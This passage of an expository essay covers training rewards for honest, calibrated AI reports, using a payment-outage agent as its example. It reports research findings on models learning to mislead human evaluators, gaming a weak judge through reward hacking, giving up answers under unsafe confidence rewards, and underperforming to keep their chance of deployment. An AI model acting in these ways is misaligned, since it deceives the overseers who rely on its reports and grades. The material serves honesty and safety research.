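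Gaertig and Simmons found that people don't mark advisers down for giving probabilities, but do dislike phrases like "I'm not sure". Most tests of reward models use such phrases, so these results may not conflict with theirs. Leng and colleagues did use numbers, but each number gave the AI's confidence in a single answer. Neither study tested a report that divides its probability among several causes, and such a report could fare better or worse.

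### Approval without correctness

A bias in the reward model matters most if it makes the trained AI more misleading. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect in two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to check each program and could run it.

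| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes on chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training raised approval in all three cases but barely improved correctness. Afterward, the first model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

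The figures for programs, however, came from training on simple tests rather than on human approval. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63). The reward imitates a hurried reviewer reasonably well, but it is very easy to exploit.

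Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim.

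The rise from 31.3% to 45.7% is no longer a sound estimate of what ordinary training does, and should not be cited without this criticism, but one corrected experiment doesn't show that the others would fail too. The argument that training on approval *can* reward misleading answers still holds, because it depends only on raters making errors that an AI can learn to exploit. How often this happens in practice is much less certain.

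### Rewarding persuasion directly

Better evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), a study in which persuasion was the stated goal. In total, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to change people's views on one of 707 political issues, then compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They also used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

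They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. The table compares this method with three other changes.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
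| Model learns to imitate persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces that of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Model receives instructions to invent information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 points |

The first row shows that selecting replies for persuasion made the claims slightly less accurate. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence reduced accuracy more, and made them 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. With the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

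The number of claims a model made seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether the claims were false. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while instructing a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive (last row). A model that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong, and the most persuasive models also tended to get a larger share of their claims wrong. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable, since imitation improved accuracy without a detectable loss of persuasion (second row).

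This suggests that rewarding the payment agent for convincing the manager would fill its reports with detail, some of it wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the people in the study were giving political opinions, and every model was told to persuade. The third row is closer to ordinary training because the two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in the training OpenAI gave them after they had learned from general text. OpenAI has not published enough about that training to show whether a reward for approval caused the change.

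### When the grader is an AI

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to grade other models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether such graders penalise hedges. Five graders received questions, reference answers, and another model's answers, with or without a hedge. The table shows how often they accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

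| AI grader | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

When grading with reference answers, GPT-4o rejected many correct answers because they were hedged, while GPT-4-turbo showed no such bias. Human graders with the same reference answers were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. That test used only 100 answers, but it suggests that people stop penalising doubt when they can see whether an answer is right.

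Graders may penalize hedges much more when they have no reference answer. When Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. The same grader had accepted nearly all hedged answers when it had a reference. An AI that grades explanations of outages will often have no reference answer either.

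Newer graders are less biased toward assertive answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Hongli Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of answers with known human preferences, then made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so. This changed 35.3% of GPT-3.5-turbo's correct verdicts, but only 10.3% of o4-mini's and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some verdicts would probably have changed by chance, so the true effect may be smaller. Models trained specifically as graders did worse, changing 26% to 68% of their correct verdicts.

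Graders can still be misled when they have the means to check facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI grader that used tools to inspect a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It still failed the work after reading a false "expert" assessment, scoring it 0.70, while a grader that didn't see the assessment gave it 0.99. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI graders saw the same image, question and answer with different explanations. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

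Adding more graders may not help much either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting among AI graders is unreliable because they tend to make the same mistakes. If every grader scores hedged answers lower, a vote among ten of them will repeat the bias.

### Better data and better grading

By 2026, the bias against doubt had weakened in some reward models but not disappeared. In Hongli Zhou and colleagues' test, assertive wording changed 21.6% of correct verdicts by an older reward model from the Skywork series and 6.3% by a newer one built on the same language model. The researchers credit larger and better-curated collections of human preferences for the improvement.

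In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested that newer Skywork model and four others, including the one Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues studied in 2024, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers. A reward model that is accurate on a subject should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge.

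The two results for the newer Skywork model are compatible. Hongli Zhou and colleagues tested it on full responses that differed in quality, while Fein and colleagues tested it on short answers in which the hedge was one of the few differences. Wording probably matters most when a grader has little else to judge by, such as when it can't check a causal story.

Part of this bias is easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in the reward models' internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and subtracted it. The models then scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked them wrongly, with no loss of average accuracy on a general test. This suggests that the models already contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but the bias against hedging had hidden it.

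Leng and colleagues corrected reward models by training them to favour high confidence on answers raters had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. This reduced calibration error, but the method treats the rater's choice as a proxy for truth. If raters chose a convincing but false story, the corrected reward model would train the AI to be confident in it.

Changing the training data can also push the bias too far the other way. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one reward model was trained on data in which the preferred answers contained more hedges. The correlation between hedging and its scores rose from 0.07 to 0.26, which may explain why it still preferred some harmful answers that contained more hedges. An AI can also exploit a tolerance for doubt. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalizes systematic hedging because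 vague descriptions can fool the grader. Each hedge above an allowance reduces the reward by about 10%, so five excess hedges reduce it by 39%. The penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified, so it could also discourage an honest description of a blurred image.

A *rubric*, a list of criteria for graders, can include whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has AI graders score this and give credit for saying exactly where the doubt lies. This is a better instruction than "choose the better answer", but the grader still has to know which answers are correct. Expert raters have an advantage if they know the subject or can investigate it. But an engineer who sees only the agent's report may know no more about the cause than the manager does, and there is little direct evidence on how experts treat hedged answers when they have no reference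 answer.

These tests covered public reward models and graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which are no longer the strongest available. The leading companies don't publish the reward models they use, so outsiders can test how the newest AI systems express doubt but can't see how much reward expressing doubt earned in training.

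## Which rewards favour an honest report?

A reward favours an honest report if an AI earns the most, on average, by giving its best answer and its true chance of being right. Several rewards have this property, and in experiments they made models much better calibrated, at least on questions like those in training. But somebody has to find out whether a claim was right before it can be scored, and that may never happen for a causal story.

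### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that guessing is then always the best policy. If the payment agent has only a 10% chance of naming the right cause, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Of ten influential tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave very little.

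Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had a slightly higher accuracy score than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model how many. If the penalty is *L* and the chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That beats the 0 points for "I don't know" only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold *t*, the examiner therefore sets

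*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), misprints the second figure as 2.) At a threshold of 75%, the payment agent should not name the settings change, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, on average.

School examiners have long penalised wrong answers. Stating the penalty in the question is new, and is meant to let a model guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

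| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1, no safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard if they judged it by accuracy but adopt it if they judged it by the penalised score. However, stating the penalty did not make the models calibrated. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment involved no training, so it shows which methods a better score would favour but not what a model would learn from being trained on it.

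A threshold also keeps useful information from the manager. An agent that says "I don't know" when it is 60% sure of its best lead withholds that lead, along with the 25% chance of database overload that justifies keeping the engineer on call. The manager needs the probabilities themselves because he has a different threshold for each decision.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A *proper scoring rule* scores probability statements so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the same squared error that measured the accuracy lost by rounding forecasts into bands. Honesty minimises the average Brier penalty, because stating *c* when the true chance is *p* adds (*c* − *p*)² to it.

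Used alone, though, this score has an obvious loophole. An agent can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add one point for a right answer. The reward becomes

1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right, and −*c*² if it is wrong.

Weighting the two cases by their chances gives the average reward:

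*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The last term disappears only when *c* equals *p*. If the agent has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%. The *p*² term rewards choosing the most probable answer, so blaming the database and honestly stating 25% confidence would earn about 0.06 on average.

This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging those penalised scores over many thresholds also rewards honest confidence. An agent that states *c* in effect answers whenever the threshold is below *c* and abstains otherwise. If each threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), which favours low thresholds, a right answer earns

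∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1 − (1 − *c*)²,

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − *t*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* = −*c*².

These are exactly Damani and colleagues' two rewards. One honest number can thus serve readers with many different thresholds.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model and with a version trained only to be correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

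| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost removed the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the correctness reward. Instructions alone reduced the error much less. When the researchers asked the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on the first set of questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

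On unfamiliar subjects, the improved model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average. It also sometimes gave contradictory answers with high confidence when it retried the same question. Similarly, the payment agent might report 70% confidence that the settings are at fault in one run, then 60% confidence that the database is at fault in the next.

In theory the confidence term doesn't reduce accuracy, but training doesn't always reach the theoretical optimum. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. Its accuracy was 52.1% with Damani and colleagues' reward and 59.5% with a reward for correctness alone. In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning, and is penalised for high confidence if its answer is wrong. This raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.7% and reduced calibration error on other subjects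 from 0.28 to 0.19.

Developers can also train the confidence statement directly. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) averages the Brier penalties for every percentage from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability that the model would write that percentage. Training on this score lowered average calibration error from 0.28 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.38 to 0.29 in another. The models trained on percentages also became better at using "high", "medium" and "low" to separate right answers from wrong ones, although the words worked slightly less well than the numbers.

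### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

A developer worried about overconfidence might double the confidence penalty. The reward would then be 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −2*c*² for a wrong one, and an honest report would earn *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average. If the agent's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, that average is −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the agent does better by giving one. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. With the doubled penalty, it earns more than an honest report whenever the agent's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

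For a proper scoring rule, their condition for avoiding it is that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one when stated confidence is close to zero. Write *f*(*c*) for the reward when right and *g*(*c*) for the reward when wrong, where *c* is the stated confidence. As an honest agent's chance *p* of being right rises, its average reward changes at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). Under a proper rule this gap never shrinks as *p* rises, so if it starts at zero or above, a better answer never lowers the average reward. With the penalty multiplied by *k*, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition holds only if *k* is at most 1. Damani and colleagues' version has *k* = 1, exactly at the limit.

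The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, fails this test no matter how large the fixed bonus for a right answer is, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. With a one-point bonus, an honest answer scores lower than a deliberately wrong one when confidence is below about 65%, so the payment agent would score higher with a deliberately wrong answer than with its 60% explanation. Developers can avoid the problem by reducing the penalty's weight and not allowing confidence values very close to 0 or 1.

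Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with safe and unsafe rewards. The table shows its accuracy on some of the questions.

| Questions | Correctness only | Standard confidence penalty | Doubled confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (BigMath), hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics (DeepMath), easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| Facts with passages removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
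| Facts with passages removed, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Facts with passages removed, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

On the factual questions, the doubled penalty did the most damage, in relative terms, on the hardest ones. In some cases a model trained on an unsafe reward wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0. This deprives the manager of a lead with a 40% chance of being right on the failures he finds hardest to explain, though it isn't exactly a lie.

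The theory shows when giving up earns more reward, but not whether a model will learn to do so in training. The model was right on only about a third of the hard BigMath questions, yet doubling the penalty barely changed its accuracy there. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good training, since training with one safe reward reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions to 33%.

Some safe rewards punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on them were generally less overconfident. A developer who wants a cautious agent should choose one of these rewards and check the agent's accuracy on hard cases, not just increase the penalty.

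### Several causes in one report

Each of these rewards scores one answer and one confidence, but the payment agent has to divide its probability among several causes. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to a list of answers, each with its own confidence. The model gets a point for every correct answer and loses the average squared error of its confidences.

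Suppose the agent lists three possible causes, the settings, the database and "something else", and exactly one is right. If it reports the likelihoods it actually believes, 60, 25 and 15%, it earns 0.815 on average. If it reports 100, 0 and 0%, it earns 0.733 on average. The honest report therefore earns more than the single-cause story, even though both name the settings as the most likely cause.

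Puri and colleagues tried this on medical cases, asking for three diagnoses per patient. Their model found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the other model, so a manager who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off.

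The answer key also limits how far these results apply to causal reports. It listed conditions that were plausible given the symptoms, and several could count as correct at once. A stated 40% for tuberculosis is therefore the chance that tuberculosis is on the list, not the chance that the patient has it. The same training on outages would teach an agent which causes are worth considering, which is useful but doesn't answer the manager's question.

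### Scoring what the reader believes

A report can contain honest numbers and still leave the wrong impression, for example if it describes the settings change vividly and mentions the database only in passing. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores the reader's beliefs. A model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

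If the payment agent's report leads the manager to assign probabilities of 60, 25 and 15% to the three causes, and those figures are correct, the average reward is −0.94. If a good story leads him to assign 90, 5 and 5% instead, it falls to −1.26. A report that pleases but misleads him therefore gets a lower average reward, whereas training on human approval could favour it. The agent gains nothing by directing him to a wrong answer, because the reward is the logarithm of the probability he assigns to whichever answer turns out to be right.

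This reward also accounts for how readers interpret words. If managers read "likely" as 50%, an agent that means 80% will earn a higher reward by writing "80%". The agent can learn this without an official scale, as long as its reader makes mistakes similar to the managers'.

Band and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in two stages. First, they had another model summarise many of the Llama model's drafts, stating confidence in each claim based on the share of drafts that made it. They trained the Llama model to write such summaries, then trained it on the reader's score. A model that imitated a reader made the forecasts, because human readers would have been too slow and expensive.

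In the final test, human and simulated readers both made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of a model trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

It also carried over to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. The researchers attribute a surprising gain in accuracy there to the model making less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A reward based on readers' answers discourages vagueness only if somebody asks about the missing detail.

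The readers were told to ignore what they already knew. A manager who has blamed the database for months won't do that, and he may misread percentages that a simulated reader extracts perfectly. A company could reduce this problem by training the simulated reader on forecasts its own managers made after reading past reports.

Most of the later methods described here score the AI's own confidence instead. Tan and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence to every sentence of a long answer and scores each sentence separately. This suits a report with many claims, but an agent could score well on every sentence and still omit the database. A reader's forecast would reveal the omission if the reader were asked what caused the failure.

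### Confessions

An AI may also know that it took a shortcut and have no incentive to mention it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a *confession*, which lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

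In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all cases, not just those with misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in 20% of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

The confession judge can make mistakes, but the model didn't learn to deceive it too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because honesty is usually easier. A model that cheated can point to exactly what it did, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than search a whole answer for hidden ones. Even if a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as an honest confession convinces the judge more often than that.

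An experiment with a weak judge supports the argument. The task was to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge when it scored the main answer. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

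Most of the missed confessions happened because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Training appeared to make confessions worse on one test, in which a model would lose its chance of deployment if it scored too well. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to keep its chance of deployment.

Models can also make false admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model about habits such as inventing citations and promoting itself. The model admitted to four habits on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, though nobody had trained those habits into it. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of the admissions may have been true, since an ordinary model can invent citations without special training. These models did not have OpenAI's confession training, but the result is a reason to check admissions as well as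 denials.

Rewarding the honest report separately from the main answer doesn't guarantee that training one leaves the other unchanged. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same model that writes the main answer, so it could in theory make that answer worse. Its own method trains an add-on to give the honest report, and developers switch the add-on off while the model does its main task.

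For the payment agent, a confession could reveal that it never opened the database logs or that it left the heavy load out of its summary. The company would have to keep the manager's reaction out of the agent's main reward, or admitting a fault would again reduce that reward. But the agent can confess only to what it did. If it sincerely blames the wrong cause, it will probably repeat the mistake in its confession.

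### When nobody learns the cause

OpenAI can train confessions without an answer key because the model has evidence about its own conduct. The model has no such advantage when it explains an outage. Damani and colleagues' reward requires someone to mark the answer right or wrong, and Band and colleagues took their questions from collections with known answers. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

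If the cause that engineers record after their own review stands in for the true cause, a proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of the record. Suppose reviewers blame a settings change in 90% of the cases where it was at fault and in 70% of the cases where it wasn't, because changes are easy to find in the logs. An agent that believes there is a 60% chance that the change was at fault should expect the record to blame it 82% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7), so it maximises its expected score by reporting 82% rather than 60%.

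The problem is worse if the reviewers read the agent's report first. The agent earns 0.82², or 0.67, by forecasting their verdict honestly. If it uses its story to persuade them to blame the settings every time, it can state 100% and earn 1. Even a proper scoring rule rewards persuasion when the report influences the verdict used to score it. The company can prevent this by having reviewers record their verdict before they see the report, although their bias towards settings changes will remain.

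### Tests and planted faults

A better substitute is to score predictions that follow from the explanation, as Karvonen and colleagues did for explanations of language models. The company can test the settings change on a copy of the service. Suppose engineers estimate beforehand that the copy will crash with 95% probability if the settings caused last night's failure, and with 10% probability if something else did. The agent's 60% probability that the settings were the cause implies a 61% chance of a crash (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10%), which the company can score against the test result the same day.

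An agent that claimed to be 100% confident that the settings were the cause, when it was less sure, would imply a 95% chance of a crash. If the correct figure is 61%, the exaggeration adds (0.95 − 0.61)², or about 0.12, to its average penalty. If the chance of a crash were instead 95% under one explanation and 85% under the other, the test would reveal less, and the same exaggeration would add only 0.0016. The reward therefore strongly favours honesty about the cause only when rival explanations predict clearly different results.

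Engineers should set the two probabilities themselves. An agent that could choose them might claim 100% for the settings and still forecast a 61% chance of a crash, keeping its confident story without being penalised. Even in a good test, a crash would show only that the change *can* bring the service down, not that it did so last night.

The company can also train the agent on failures it has planted, since it knows their causes. If it can replay the same traffic with and without the fault, it can compare the two outcomes, which nobody can do for a real outage. Some of these failures can require both a bad setting and a busy database, provided the answer key allows for two causes. Damani and colleagues' reward, or the version for several answers, then works as intended.

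That honesty is hard to transfer to real failures, since Damani and colleagues' model was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. Calibration also depends on the mix of causes. Suppose settings changes cause half of the planted failures but only 20% of real ones, and the agent sees evidence that is three times as probable if the settings are at fault as it is otherwise. The probability that the settings are at fault is then 75% for a planted failure and 43% for a real one. An agent that always assumed the training mix would be calibrated on the planted failures but 32 points too confident in blaming the settings for this real one. The company could match the mix if it knew the true causes of its past outages, but it often lacks that information.

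Some explanations can't be checked against a test copy or a later event. The company should probably leave these out of the reward, because any grade would depend on how convincing they sound. It can still reward the forecasts in the same report, including the chance of another failure tonight, which the manager needs for his decision about the engineer.

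## What should the report to the overseer look like?

A good report gives the manager one clear main message, with the likelihoods of the other causes in the same paragraph. The manager asked for "the reason" for the payment failure, and an agent that gives him exactly that might write:

> A settings change at 1 a.m. caused last night's payment failure. It shortened a timeout, so payment requests began to fail and retry. The retries overloaded the database, and the service stopped at 2 a.m. An automatic restart brought it back at 3. Undoing the change will prevent another failure.

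An agent that wants to report its doubt as well could write:

> A settings change at 1 a.m. is the likely cause of last night's payment failure (60%), and engineers should undo it now. Database overload is unlikely to be the cause (25%), but the risk is high enough to keep a database engineer on call tonight. Another cause, or the two together, is very unlikely (15%). Confidence in these figures is moderate because the database logs from 1 to 2 a.m. are missing. Engineers expect to recover them by noon. The observed facts are that the change shortened a timeout, the first payment errors came four minutes later, and the database was already under unusually heavy load. The inference is that the shorter timeout made payment requests fail and retry until the database stopped responding. Short timeouts often cause this kind of error, and the errors began soon after the change. However, heavy load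 can cause the same errors, and the service ran for almost an hour before it stopped. Of the last 20 similar failures, engineers traced 8 to settings changes, 8 to database overload and 4 to other causes. If the missing logs show the database stalling before the retries built up, overload becomes the most likely cause. If a test copy with the new settings fails under light load, the settings change becomes more likely.

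### Support for each feature

Some features of the second report have support from experiments on readers. Others rest mainly on official practice and on reasoning.

| Feature | Tested on readers | US intelligence standards |
|---|---|---|
| Clear main message first | Indirectly | Required |
| Number in the sentence | Yes | Not required |
| Confidence stated separately | In part | Required |
| Observation apart from inference | Not directly | Required |
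| Case for and against the leading cause | Yes, but inconclusively | Alternatives required |
| Findings that would change the judgement | Not directly | Required where appropriate |

The evidence is strongest for the number, which brought readers closer to the intended meaning in all four experiments on official scales. The word beside it follows official practice but adds little, so a company with no official vocabulary could leave it out. The sentence about overload also states what the risk justifies, in case the manager dismisses anything called "unlikely".

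The case for including a main message rests partly on experiments in which people based decisions on the gist of a choice rather than its exact figures, but those experiments didn't use causal reports. People can also distinguish the different meanings of "confidence", which gives some support for stating confidence separately.

The case for separating observation from inference rests mostly on argument rather than empirical evidence. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US intelligence analyst, describes what this separation would require of an AI tool. If a surveillance team saw a suspect drive through red lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those facts before it calls the driving evasive, and should cite a source for that interpretation. "The retries overloaded the database" is also an interpretation. The logs may show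 that retries and load both rose, but an engineer has to judge whether one caused the other. McMahon would also have the tool explain why each alternative is less persuasive than its main judgement.

Naming what would change the judgement has also had little direct testing, but the reasoning for it is strong. Engineers learn what to check next, and the agent has a harder time explaining away an awkward result afterwards.

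### Weighing the alternatives

To write the case for and against each cause, the agent needs a way to weigh evidence. Intelligence services teach the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and removes items that don't help to choose between hypotheses. The hypothesis with the least evidence *against* it ranks first.

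This rule can favour vague explanations. "Something else went wrong" predicts so little that hardly any log entry can contradict it. Dhami et al. (2019) also point out that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others.

ACH can also discard useful evidence. The 20 earlier failures suggest starting probabilities of 40% for a settings change, 40% for database overload and 20% for anything else. Suppose engineers expect errors like last night's in 60% of failures caused by a settings change, 25% of those caused by database overload and 30% of the rest. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding percentage gives 0.24, 0.10 and 0.06. Dividing these by their total, 0.40, gives the agent's 60%, 25% and 15%. An analyst using ACH might mark the errors as consistent with all three causes and remove them, even though they raised the probability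 of a settings change from 40% to 60%.

Experiments on ACH have had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the one closest to the payment case. In it, 24 employees of a research company judged three possible causes of a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established the cause. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and half the participants filled in an ACH table as they went. People gave more weight to evidence for the cause they already favoured. ACH reduced this bias, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis, and the groups were very small.

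Later experiments were larger and less encouraging. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 analysts. Those who had learned and used ACH were no more accurate than the others, and their judgements were less consistent.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in legal psychology to assess an allegation of child abuse. Participants believed they were working for the defence, the accuser's side or the court. Using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had no significant effect on how credible they found the allegation or on which evidence they emphasised. But the comparison group also had to test alternative explanations, as German courts require. The result therefore suggests that the ACH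 table adds little to that practice, but doesn't show that the practice is useless.

Telling people to consider both sides doesn't reliably work either. Otzipka and Volbert cite experiments by Sauerland and colleagues in which participants stayed biased towards the side that had hired them, even when they were given that instruction or three alternative scenarios. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, are more hopeful about procedures that *require* contrary reasons. People easily find reasons for an explanation they favour, but they can also produce reasons against it if they must. One such procedure helped physicians make better use of what they knew. This is some reason to give the agent a compulsory "against" section instead of a general instruction to be balanced, although these experiments tested people, not AI systems.

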